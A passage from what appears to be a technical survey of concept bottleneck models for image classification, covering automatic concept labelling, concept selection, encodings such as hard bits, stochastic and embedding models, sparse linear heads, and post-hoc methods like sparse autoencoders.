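| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

Task accuracy was a poor guide to concept quality. On CelebA, all three VLM-based methods beat the human-labelled CBM at the task, but their concepts were much worse. On CUB, Label-Free CBM and the human-labelled CBM did about equally well at the task, but Label-Free CBM had a concept AUC of 0.25 and the human-labelled CBM had 0.91.

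The exact AUC values call for some caution because Debole and colleagues do not explain why so many models would do worse than guessing, which gives 0.5. A value of 0.25 means that a concept usually scores higher in images without it than in images with it. The direct comparison of labels doesn't have this problem, and it also shows that most VLM labels are much worse than human ones.

The VLM-based models had lower task scores on CUB than in their original papers, which used longer lists of concepts. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list passes on more information about the label, even if the concepts are meaningless. That fits Tapli and colleagues' success with random strings of letters.

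All three labellers are old by autumn 2026 standards. Debole and colleagues thought larger models might label better but left them out because of the cost. Asking about each concept separately takes more than 500,000 questions for CUB's 4,800 training images. Today's multimodal models probably label better, but these results don't show by how much.

### When the class gets into the labels

An automatic labeller can also infer concept labels from the class instead of the image. Debole and colleagues' prompt for LLaVA-Phi3 begins by naming the image's class. If the class is "cardinal" and the question is whether the bird has a red belly, the model can answer from associations learned in training, without using the photograph. On CelebA the class is the person's gender, so the label for a mustache may depend on the prompt as well as the face. Leaving the class out of the prompt avoids this and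 takes no extra work.

VLG-CBM uses the class at an earlier step. Its detector searches each image only for the concepts listed for that image's class, so a concept is never labeled present in a class whose list omits it. If the language model lists "yellow legs" for one gull species but omits it for another, every photograph of the second species becomes a negative example for that concept, even if the bird's legs are yellow. Searching every image for every concept would prevent this, but it takes more computation and gives the detector more chances to find things that aren't there.

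Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to improve the list itself. They collect descriptions of each class from specialist websites and have GPT-3.5 write concepts from those descriptions instead of from memory. This should reduce invented and missing concepts. But they then treat every concept of a class as positive for all its images, and the rest as negative. Their concept loss is

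$$L = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in +} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i \in +} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{i \in -} e^{s_i/\tau}},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of concept $i$, the plus and minus signs stand for positive and negative concepts, and $\tau$ is a constant. Since the positive concepts are added together, one very high score can make the loss small. A bird with a clearly visible curved beak can therefore have a low score for its hidden red belly. That is more forgiving than requiring every concept to score 1, but nothing in the loss tells the model which part is hidden.

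Zhong and colleagues report higher classification accuracy than earlier CBMs. This is weak evidence that the concept scores follow what is visible, because labels that encode the class should help with classification even if the scores don't.

### Noise, duplicates and concepts nobody can see

Label noise harms rare concepts most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images show a crest, and a VLM finds 18 of them but also reports a crest in 5% of the other images. That adds 49 false positives, so only 18 of its 67 positive labels (27%) are correct, even though its overall accuracy is almost 95%. A designer should therefore check precision and recall for each concept on a sample that includes enough positive examples.

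Duplicate concepts make corrections less effective. If a model has both "four wheels" and "4 wheels", the head may divide the weight between them, and a person who corrects one leaves the other wrong. Comparing the phrases will find this pair, but it will miss "octagonal" and the word "stop", which have different meanings and identical labels in the German data. Comparing the columns of labels will find that second pair. The designer shouldn't merge those two concepts, and she needs images that show one without the other.

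Debole and colleagues found concepts in the published CUB lists that no photograph could show. Label-Free CBM's list included "a Mohs hardness of 10", and LaBo's included "song is a trill". VLG-CBM requires a box for each concept, but one false detection anywhere in the dataset is enough to keep a concept on its list, which included "a loud caw" and the irrelevant "a trackpad or mouse". Requiring boxes in at least 20 images would be stricter, but the simplest remedy is for someone to read the list, which would take a few minutes for Label-Free CBM's 211 bird concepts.

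### When to add, merge or drop a concept

The following procedure combines these checks:

1. Write a table of classes and concepts, and look for classes with identical rows.
2. Ask an expert or a language model what distinguishes those classes.
3. Drop any suggestion that a person can't judge from the image alone.
4. Merge suggestions that mean the same thing.
5. Calculate how much information each remaining suggestion adds to the current concepts, and add the most useful one. Then add others wherever a single wrong score could still confuse two classes.
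6. Have the VLM label the same images that two people used to test the concept's specification. If the people still can't agree, drop the concept. If only the VLM is wrong, use human labels.
7. Drop old concepts that add no information, unless people need them for another purpose.

In the four-sign example, "no entry" and "yield" have the same row, which leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the class. Suppose the expert and the language model suggest five ways to tell the two signs apart.

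| Concept | Signs that have it | Information added to the original three concepts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | Yield | 0.5 bits | Add |
| Three-sided | Yield | 0.5 bits | Merge with "triangular" |
| Tells drivers to give way | Yield | 0.5 bits | Drop, because it describes the sign's meaning and not its appearance |
| White bar | No entry | 0.5 bits | Add as a safeguard |
| Round | Speed limit, no entry | 0.5 bits | Add as a safeguard |
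| Red (already in the set) | All four | None | Drop unless signs of other colours will join |

"Triangular" alone completes the set, and "white bar" and "round" then add no information. But with only "triangular", a single missed triangle turns "yield" into "no entry". With all three, the two signs differ on three concepts, so a head that picks the nearest row can't confuse them because of one wrong score. "Round" also helps because two different signs share it, so its detector can't simply look for digits or for the white bar.

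The designer needs to recheck the table whenever the classes change. If triangular warning signs are added, "triangular" will no longer be unique to "yield", and the designer will have to split that concept by which way the triangle points, as Heidemann and colleagues did.

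## Encoding the concepts and designing the module that reads them

The table of classes and concepts contains only 0s and 1s, but the encoder can pass the head a probability for each concept, a joint distribution over all the concepts, or a vector for each concept. It can also add unnamed values. Richer encodings carry more information, which often improves accuracy, but the names and scores a person reads then account for less of what the head receives.

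### Hard bits

A hard CBM passes a 0 or a 1 for each concept. The simplest way to get a bit is to round the probability, so the snow-covered stop sign's octagonal score of 0.20 would become 0. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), sample instead. Their model draws many sets of bits from the probabilities, applies the head to each set and averages the results:

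$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid x)}\big[p(y \mid c)\big] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p\big(y \mid c^{(m)}\big).$$

With the paper's setting of $M = 200$, the "octagonal" bit for the snowy sign would be 1 in about 40 samples and 0 in the rest. The head trains on true concept values, which are also bits, so it cannot learn a code based on small differences between scores. A person can read each concept as a 0 or a 1, or as the probability behind it, and can correct a concept by setting its bit to the correct value in every sample.

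### Probabilities and logits

A soft CBM passes the concept scores themselves, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$, and needs no sampling. Each score is either a probability $p$ or its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The snowy sign's score for "octagonal" is 0.20 as a probability and −1.39 as a logit.

Probabilities near 0 or 1 can be almost equal even when their logits are far apart. For example, the logits of 0.99 and 0.9999 are 4.6 and 9.2. Koh and colleagues suspect that this compression makes training harder, which would explain why their joint bird model was less accurate with probabilities than with logits.

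Probabilities are easier to correct than logits, because a person can enter 0 or 1. Replacing a logit with the 5th or 95th percentile can move it in the wrong direction. For example, if the encoder already gives "red wing" a logit above the 95th percentile, confirming that the wing is red lowers the logit.

Soft scores tend to give better task accuracy but are prone to leakage. Havasi and colleagues give the example of an encoder that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" when it recognises a cat and does the reverse for a dog, so the head can tell the two apart even though both animals have both features. In their bird tests, the best soft model identified 82.7% of species and the hard model 79.5%. The hard model also had an extra layer in its head, so the gap might have been wider if the heads had been the same.

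### Letting one correction update other concepts

Neither encoding links one concept to another. If a photograph is too dark to tell a red belly from a rufous one, the encoder may give each a probability of 0.5. Sampling the two concepts independently then gives the bird both belly colours a quarter of the time and neither colour another quarter of the time.

Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive encoder avoids this by predicting the concepts in a fixed order, each from the image and the bits already drawn:

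$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k} p\big(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}\big).$$

The probability of "rufous" might fall to 0.02 if the model has drawn "red" and rise to 0.98 if it has drawn "not red". Correcting "red" therefore also changes the probability of "rufous".

The model draws "red" before "rufous", so a correction to "rufous" has to affect a concept that was drawn earlier. When a person sets "rufous" to 1, the model still draws "red" half the time, but it weights each sample by how probable the correction was given the earlier draws. Samples with a red belly get a weight of 0.02 and the others get 0.98, so the weighted average probability of "red" falls from 0.5 to 0.02.

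On CUB, the autoregressive model predicted all 112 concepts correctly in 81.4% of images, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary hard model. Species accuracy rose less, from 79.5% to 81.7%. Some of the gain in concept accuracy may come from the majority-vote labels, because once the first few concepts have narrowed down the species, the encoder can fill in the rest without detecting them in the image.

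Drawing 112 concepts in sequence is also slow. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured a test time about 15 times that of a hard CBM. Their own model draws all the concepts together from a multivariate normal distribution over the logits:

$$\eta \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)\big).$$

The vector $\mu$ contains the expected logits, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes which concepts tend to rise and fall together. The model converts the sampled logits to probabilities and then to bits for the head. If $S$ is the set of corrected concepts and $R$ the rest, a correction that moves the logits in $S$ to $\eta'_S$ changes the expected logits of the others to

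$$\bar{\mu}_R = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S).$$

Suppose the encoder misreads a yellow warbler, giving "yellow primary colour" an expected logit of −0.50 and "yellow crown" one of −1.00. Both logits have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8.

1. A person sets "yellow primary colour" to 1.
2. The model moves that concept's logit upwards as far as a 99% confidence region allows, which is 2.58 standard deviations for a single concept. The new logit is 2.08.
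3. The expected logit of "yellow crown" becomes $-1.00 + 0.8 \times 2.58 = 1.06$. At the expected logit, its probability rises from 0.27 to 0.74.
4. The head receives 1 for the primary colour, along with newly sampled bits for the crown and the other concepts.

Unlike the percentile rule, the confidence region guarantees that the logit moves in the right direction. But the correction updates the crown score through a correlation, without re-examining the image. A male American goldfinch is yellow with a black cap, so the same correction could make a correct crown score wrong.

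Before any corrections, Vandenhirtz and colleagues' stochastic model classified CUB species with 69.9% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for the autoregressive model and 67.7% for the hard CBM. The autoregressive figure is 12 points below Havasi and colleagues' result for the same design, so accuracies from different papers are weak evidence of which encoding is better. The stochastic model's advantage was clearest when a person corrected only a few concepts. When nearly all of them were corrected, the autoregressive model matched or beat it. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this to the autoregressive model's head having been trained on true concept values.

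A designer can use one covariance matrix for the whole dataset or have the encoder predict one for each image. A single matrix is easier to inspect, but the per-image version was more accurate on photographs. Either way, the number of distinct entries in a matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts, from 6,328 for 112 concepts to almost 400,000 for the 892 concepts in the largest test.

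*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) adds a covariance matrix to an existing CBM by freezing the CBM and training only a new part that supplies the matrix. This took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the original model. On CUB, the only dataset tested, species accuracy rose from 67.4% to 68.4%. Corrections also became more effective, although the first few helped less than in a stochastic model trained from scratch. Switching the new part off restores the original predictions exactly, which could matter if a regulator has approved the original model.

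### A vector for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, represent each concept by a vector. From the image, the encoder computes a vector $v^+$ for the concept's presence and another, $v^-$, for its absence. A scoring function turns the pair into a probability $p$, and the head receives the mixture

$$v = p\,v^+ + (1-p)\,v^-.$$

With vectors of two entries, the snow-covered stop sign might have $v^+ = (2, 1)$ and $v^- = (-1, 3)$ for "octagonal", with a probability of 0.20. The head then receives

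$$0.2 \times (2, 1) + 0.8 \times (-1, 3) = (-0.4,\ 2.6).$$

If the head's weights for "stop" are $(1, -0.5)$, this adds −1.7 to the score for "stop". If a person replaces the probability of 0.20 with 1, the mixture becomes $(2, 1)$ and the contribution rises to 1.5.

Setting the probability to 1 selects the "present" vector but does not change its contents. The encoder computes that vector from the image, so another stop sign's vector might be $(1.5, 2)$, which contributes only 0.5. Setting "octagonal" to 1 therefore has no fixed effect on the output, whereas with a hard bit and a linear head it always has the same effect. With 112 concepts and 16 entries per vector, the person sees 112 numbers while the head receives 1,792.

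To make the head respond to corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replace each probability with the concept's true value a quarter of the time during training, a method called RandInt. Without RandInt, corrections had much less effect.

Vectors help most when the concept set is incomplete. On celebrity portraits with only six concepts and 256 classes, the embedding model was about 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. The model also lost little accuracy when a simulated expert made a few wrong corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the wrong vector of a pair carries useful information about the class. If so, the robustness has a drawback, because the head relies partly on something other than the concept the person changed. Their plots of the "white wings" vectors are consistent with this. Birds with white wings form one cluster,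 and within it, birds of the same species lie close together.

Probabilistic CBMs (Kim et al., 2023) represent uncertainty with a normal distribution over each concept's vector. According to Vandenhirtz et al., these distributions include no correlations between concepts, so correcting one concept does not update the others.

### Adding unnamed values

A hybrid model concatenates the concept scores with a side channel of values $r$ that are not tied to named concepts, so that $\hat{y} = f([\hat{c}, r])$. Other residual models add a second prediction, made directly from the network's features, to the prediction from the concepts. Both designs let the head use information that the concept set lacks, but Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) warn that an unconstrained residual also introduces leakage. A person can correct only the named concepts, and the correction does not change the predicted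 class if the unnamed values already determine it.

Test results differ on how often that happens. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' experiments, corrections had little effect on the accuracy of hybrid models. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections worked about as well with a side channel as without one, except in bird models with only one or two groups of concepts. The side channel in their bird models had just 100 bits, whereas each hybrid model passed as many numbers as an embedding model. Havasi and colleagues also trained the head on true concept values, which made it more likely to rely on them.

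They can also switch the side channel off by having a small network guess the unnamed bits from the named concepts. Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of how complete the concept set is:

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}.$$

For the four traffic signs with the three original concepts, the concepts provide 1.5 of the 2 bits, so $C = 0.75$.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, extend the normal distribution to the side channel. Concept logits $z_c$ and unnamed logits $z_r$ share one covariance matrix, so correcting all the concepts also moves the expected unnamed values:

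$$\bar{\mu}_r = \mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(z'_c - \mu_c).$$

An extra training loss penalises the model if it predicts the wrong label after all the concepts have been set to their true values. The tests used two datasets, CUB and AwA2 (animal photographs in 50 classes), and each dataset had a full concept set and a much smaller one. The side channel had 20 bits.

| Task accuracy before corrections | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
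|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic CBM | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic CBM | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Network without concepts | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Linear head on true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

With complete concept sets, the choice of encoding changed accuracy by at most about 2 points, but with the small sets the extra capacity added about 20 points. On AwA2 with nine concepts, the residual model beat the linear head that was given the true concepts, so it must have used information the concepts lack. On CUB with 22 concepts, the true concept values alone give 84.9% accuracy, so most of the hard model's errors came from wrong concept scores. The side channel on CUB therefore probably compensates for poor concept predictions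 as well as missing concepts.

Correcting all 22 concepts raised the residual model's accuracy on CUB above 90%. When Marcou and colleagues enlarged the side channel to 500 bits, corrections barely changed accuracy without the extra loss, but with it they worked about as well as at 20 bits. A designer who adds a side channel should therefore train the model on corrected concepts, especially if the channel is large. This may not be enough for every design, since RandInt did not help hybrid models in the 2022 experiments.

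### Linear heads and the number of effective concepts

A linear head computes the score of class $j$ as $b_j + \sum_i W_{ji}\hat{c}_i$, so each concept contributes its score times a fixed weight. A person can list the contributions, but with hundreds of concepts the list is too long to read. A sparse linear head sets most of the weights to zero. Srivastava and colleagues train theirs by adding to the task loss the penalty

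$$\lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert W\rVert_1\Big],$$

where the second term pushes small weights to exactly zero. They start with a $\lambda$ large enough to give the sparsest head and lower it until the head uses about the number of concepts they want. They then remove the smallest weights to reach that number exactly.

The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class:

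$$\mathrm{NEC}(W) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\{W_{ji}\neq 0\},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $k$ the number of concepts. In the original traffic-sign head, "stop" uses one concept, "speed limit" uses one and "no entry" uses two, so the NEC is 4/3.

Comparing models at different NECs can be misleading, because a head that uses enough concepts does well even if they are meaningless. Srivastava and colleagues prove this for a concept layer with random weights. If the network's features have $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier on $k$ random concepts can approximate any linear classifier on the features, with an expected squared error of at most

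$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{for } k<d,$$

and zero for $k \ge d$. Here $w$ contains the original classifier's weights, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With as many random concepts as features, the head can undo the random mixing completely.

The effect is large. On CUB with CLIP features, random concepts scored 25.4% at an NEC of 5 but averaged 40.1% over NECs from 5 to 30. On the same two measures, Label-Free CBM rose from 31.4% to 52.7%, and VLG-CBM only from 60.4% to 66.0%. A model with worse concepts can therefore look better than a rival if it is tested at 30 concepts per class and the rival at five.

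A low NEC also makes short explanations more faithful to the model's decision. Many interfaces display only the five largest contributions to a decision. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class, 49% of Label-Free CBM's bird predictions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's. Only 0.12% changed for VLG-CBM, which they had trained to an NEC of 5.

However, NEC is an average, so it can be low even when a few classes use dozens of concepts. It also ignores how much information each concept carries, so a concept that passes 16 numbers would count the same as one that passes a single bit. Comparing models at equal NEC also puts those with a dense head at a disadvantage, because every class uses every concept. At an NEC of 5, such a model has only five concepts for all 200 bird species, while a sparse head can choose a different five for each one.

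### Rules, energies and permitted dependencies

A rule-based head is useful when people already know how the concepts determine the class. A designer could write "stop if octagonal and red" and check the rule without any data. The head would reject a blue octagon, unlike the linear head that ignored "red". But when the rule is applied to hard bits, failing to detect the octagon is enough to make the head miss the stop sign. Heidemann and colleagues' nearest-row aggregator tolerates errors better because it accepts the closest match.

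Energy-based CBMs, introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2024, connect the image, concepts and label through a single function. In general, such a function $E(x, c, y)$ is low when the three fit together, and the model searches for

$$(\hat{c}, \hat{y}) = \arg\min_{c,\,y} E(x, c, y).$$

To intervene, a person fixes one concept and the model searches again, so related concepts and the label can change too. The search takes more computation than a single pass through a linear head, and the energy is hard to interpret. If the energy function links the image directly to the label, that link is also a side channel around the concepts. There is little independent evidence of how well the model performs. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to include it in their comparison but could not get satisfactory results from it.

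The CREAM model lets the designer draw a graph of permitted dependencies. For pictures of clothing, the graph links "clothes" to "tops", and "tops" to the classes "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt". Binary masks remove every other connection, so the score for "T-shirt" can depend directly on "tops" but not on "shoes". An optional side channel adds one unnamed value per class. During training, the model randomly drops the whole side channel, which encourages the head to use the concepts first.

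The clothing data has eight concepts, which are too few to separate all ten classes. A linear head on the true concept values reaches only 60.0% accuracy.

| Clothing data, eight concepts | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 91.2% |
| CREAM without side channel | 57.1% |
| CREAM with side channel | 92.4% |
| Network without concepts | 92.7% |

The ordinary CBM has no explicit side channel, yet its accuracy is 31 points higher than that obtained from the true concepts, a clear sign of leakage. CREAM's accuracy stays below 60% without its side channel and recovers when the channel is added. Because this channel is explicit, the designer can measure how much the predictions depend on it. Kalampalikis and colleagues do this with a score that divides the concepts' contribution to performance by the combined contribution of the concepts and the side channel, and they recommend keeping it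 above 0.5.

The graph also reduces the work of correcting the model, because only six of the eight concepts connect directly to a class. On CUB, CREAM's species accuracy was 72.9%, slightly below the ordinary CBM's 73.8%. It took about 2.5 times as long to train as the ordinary CBM, compared with 9 times for the stochastic model and 14 times for the autoregressive one. Vandenhirtz and colleagues had measured no such difference. Kalampalikis and colleagues froze the image network, so the concept layers probably accounted for more of the training time.

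If the graph wrongly omits a link, the head can't use a concept it needs. The masks also don't force the head to use the connections they allow. If a designer permits "stop" to depend on "red" but every training sign is red, the head may learn to ignore the colour. To make it use "red", she needs to write a rule or add octagonal signs in other colours to the training data.

### Choosing an encoding

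If the concept set is complete, hard bits are a sensible default because extra capacity adds so little accuracy. A covariance matrix is worth adding if people will often correct related concepts. If the set is incomplete, adding concepts is better than adding capacity. If nobody can name what is missing, a small side channel at least keeps the unnamed information separate from the named concepts, whereas embeddings mix the two.

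| Encoding | Capacity with 112 concepts | Readability | Ease of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bits | 112 bits | High: the bits are all the head receives | Easy: set the bit |
| Probabilities | 112 numbers from 0 to 1 | Fairly high, but small differences may carry hidden information | Easy: enter 0 or 1 |
| Logits | 112 unbounded numbers | Medium: people have to convert them to probabilities | Awkward: someone has to choose a value |
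| Autoregressive bits | 112 bits | High, but the links between concepts are hidden in a network | Easy and updates related concepts, but slow to compute |
| Stochastic bits | 112 bits | High, and people can inspect the correlations | Easy and updates related concepts, sometimes wrongly |
| Concept embeddings | 1,792 numbers at 16 per concept | Low: people see the probabilities but not the vectors | Easy to carry out, but the effect varies between images |
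| Concepts plus a side channel | 112 values plus the unnamed ones | Partial: the unnamed values have no stated meaning | Easy to carry out, but may have little effect without suitable training |

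## Adding an interface to a network that is already trained

The designs so far are mostly for networks trained with an interface in mind. Often, though, a designer starts with a network that already classifies well and whose training images have no concept labels.

A designer can add a concept-based interface to a trained network by replacing the activations at one layer or by describing them. To replace them, the designer cuts the network at that layer, converts the activations into concept scores, and trains a new head on the scores. The new model's predictions will differ somewhat from the original's. The designer can instead leave the network unchanged and identify which concepts its activations contain. This keeps the predictions exactly the same, but the later layers may use information that the description omits.

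### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replace the activations just before the final classifier:

1. For each concept, they collect 50 images that show it and 50 that do not. These can come from a different dataset.
2. They run the images through the frozen network and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The vector $c_i$ perpendicular to the boundary between the groups is the concept's direction.
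3. They score a new image by projecting its activation vector $f(x)$ onto each direction, $\hat{c}_i = \langle f(x), c_i\rangle / \lVert c_i\rVert^2$.
4. They train a sparse linear head on the scores.

Suppose each activation has two entries. The direction for "octagonal" is $(1, 0)$, and the direction for "red" is $(1, 1)$. An image with the activation $(3, 1)$ scores 3 for "octagonal" and $(3+1)/2 = 2$ for "red". Because the two directions are not perpendicular, an activation of $(1, 0)$, which lies entirely along "octagonal", still scores 0.5 for "red".

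If the frozen network is CLIP's image encoder, the designer needs no example images, because CLIP's vector for a phrase can serve as the direction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this method does not work with other networks.

When the concepts are too few for the task, the designer can add a residual, which is a linear function of the original activations, to the concept head's output. The residual is a side channel, but it is trained last, with the concept head frozen, so the designer can remove it and recover the concept-only model.

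| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 170 concepts (accuracy) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CUB, 112 concepts (accuracy) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| HAM10000 skin lesions, 8 concepts (AUC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC skin lesions, 8 concepts (AUC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Eight concepts were nearly enough for the first set of skin lesions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual changes the concept-based prediction only when that prediction is wrong. On CIFAR-100, however, adding the residual raises accuracy by 16 points, so it must change the prediction for at least 16% of the images.

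The linear head also lets a person correct the whole model, whereas an intervention corrects its prediction for one image. If the head gives weight to a concept that appears alongside a class only by coincidence, they can delete that weight. In a user study, such edits improved accuracy in a new setting without retraining or images from that setting.

### Concept directions from the wrong images

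Borrowing concept examples from another dataset assumes that the network represents a concept the same way in both datasets. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* using Elements, a set of artificial pictures in which every object has a shape, a colour and a texture. The task was to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes.

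Each concept layer was tested with two heads. One was trained on the concept scores in the usual way. The other was a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right, so it works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

| How the concept layer was trained | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained head | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
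| Very different images, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, a quarter of the labels random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, CLIP labels (Label-Free CBM) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, Grounding DINO labels (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every trained head was almost perfect, even the one that used concepts so poor that the fixed rule barely beat guessing. The 85% concept accuracy in the last row is also misleading. Any one picture lacks most of the concepts, so a layer that seldom marks a concept as present is usually right. Grounding DINO had trouble finding these shapes at all. Plain shapes on a white background are unusually hard for models trained on photographs, so I don't expect failures this extreme on birds.

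The random noise did little harm because of how label errors affect training. At the point where training on the faulty labels settles, the push towards the correct solution is proportional to the average of

$$\big(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x)\big)\, f(x),$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is the label used, $c^*$ the true one and $f(x)$ the activation vector. Random errors cancel out in this average. But if a labeller reports a boat whenever it detects water, its errors line up with the activations for water, and the "boat" direction turns towards water.

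A designer can test borrowed concept images without labelling anything by training a classifier to tell their activations apart from those of the task images. If the classifier's error rate is $\varepsilon$, the quantity $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$ is 0 when the two sets of activations are indistinguishable and 2 when they are completely distinct. On Elements, this quantity had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the concept layer's actual loss of accuracy. It does not measure whether the concept labels are correct.

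### Concept whitening

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, deals with overlapping directions by changing the layer itself. It takes the place of a normalisation layer and computes

$$z = Q^\top W (h - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}, \qquad Q^\top Q = I,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the activations $h$ and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Multiplying by $W$ whitens the activations, which means that the entries become uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The matrix $Q$ then rotates them. Training chooses the rotation that gives images of concept $j$ the highest average value on axis $j$. If striped images have a whitened activation of $(0.6, 0.8)$, for example, a rotation can turn this into $(1, 0)$, so that the first axis stands for "striped". Rotating whitened data leaves it white, so lining up the axes brings back no correlations. The rest of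 the network needs some further training to adapt to the new values.

Concept whitening makes a layer's axes uncorrelated, which is a poor fit for concepts that occur together. Nearly all birds with a yellow crown have some other yellow part, so two uncorrelated axes can't both follow these concepts exactly. A layer with 512 axes and ten named concepts also passes on 502 unnamed values, so concept whitening organises the layer without making it a true bottleneck.

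### Taking the concepts from the network

All these methods begin with a list of names, and the network may not have learned the concepts on it. Several newer ones look for the network's own features first. Many use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector $a$ as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top(a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^\top h + b_D.$$

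Each entry of $h$ measures how strongly one feature is present, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises $\lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $h$ to zero.

Discover-then-Name, a 2024 method by Rao and colleagues, trains an SAE on CLIP's image vectors and uses $h$ directly as the concept layer. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the method names each feature after the text whose CLIP vector is nearest to the feature's decoder vector. This requires no labels, but every feature gets a name, even if the nearest text fits it badly. In one of the 2026 paper's examples, the concepts behind a prediction for a bird photograph include "kramer" and "flea".

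Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use the SAE only to find candidates. A multimodal language model describes the images that activate each feature most, and a second language model condenses the descriptions into short phrases and discards those that are not visible or not relevant to the task. An algorithm then picks phrases one at a time, always taking the one that most improves the reconstruction of the image vectors. The resulting model, PCBM-ReD, writes each image vector as

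$$I = \sum_j w_j c_j + \epsilon,$$

where $c_j$ is CLIP's vector for phrase $j$ and only a few of the weights $w_j$ are non-zero. It drops the remainder $\epsilon$ and passes the sum to a linear head, so the weights act as concept scores.

Finding the weights together reduces the overlap problem. In the two-entry example, the activation $(1, 0)$ is exactly 1 × "octagonal" + 0 × "red", whereas separate projections gave "red" a score of 0.5.

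PCBM-ReD classified an average of 87.0% of images correctly across 11 datasets, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on the original CLIP vectors and 85.7% for LaBo. Without any labeled training images, PCBM-ReD and CLIP both reached 69.7%. Accuracy improved little beyond about 300 concepts.

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, use concepts without names. They split a matrix of activations into concept vectors and non-negative amounts of each, and show a person the image crops that best match each vector. When they removed the saw blade from a photograph, the matching concept's score fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25.

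Schrodi and colleagues are mainly concerned with the number of concepts that affect each image's classification. A sparse head uses only a few concepts per class, but with 1,000 classes almost every concept matters to some class. On ImageNet, an average of 4,238 concepts influenced each classification in Label-Free CBM and 3,019 in VLG-CBM, even at five concepts per class. They therefore keep only the highest concept scores for each image and set the others to zero before the head. Their model used 42 of its 3,000 concepts per image and was more accurate than the earlier methods in most comparisons.

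### From SAE features to a trained concept layer

De Santis and colleagues combine an SAE with labels from a multimodal language model. Their method works with any trained image classifier:

1. An SAE learns 512 features from the activations of a bird or skin-lesion classifier, or 8,192 from those of an ImageNet classifier. They discard features that hardly ever activate, as long as doing so barely affects the original classifier's output.
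2. GPT-4.1 names each feature. It sees ten images that activate the feature strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the second group look similar to the first, so the name has to pick out what differs. The prompt forbids class names, and features with almost identical names merge. This leaves 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.
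3. GPT-4.1 marks whether each concept is present in up to about 1,000 images, half of which activate the feature. It labels them in grids of 25, next to a reference grid of the images that activate the feature most.
4. A new concept layer learns from these labels and ignores the image–concept pairs that have none.
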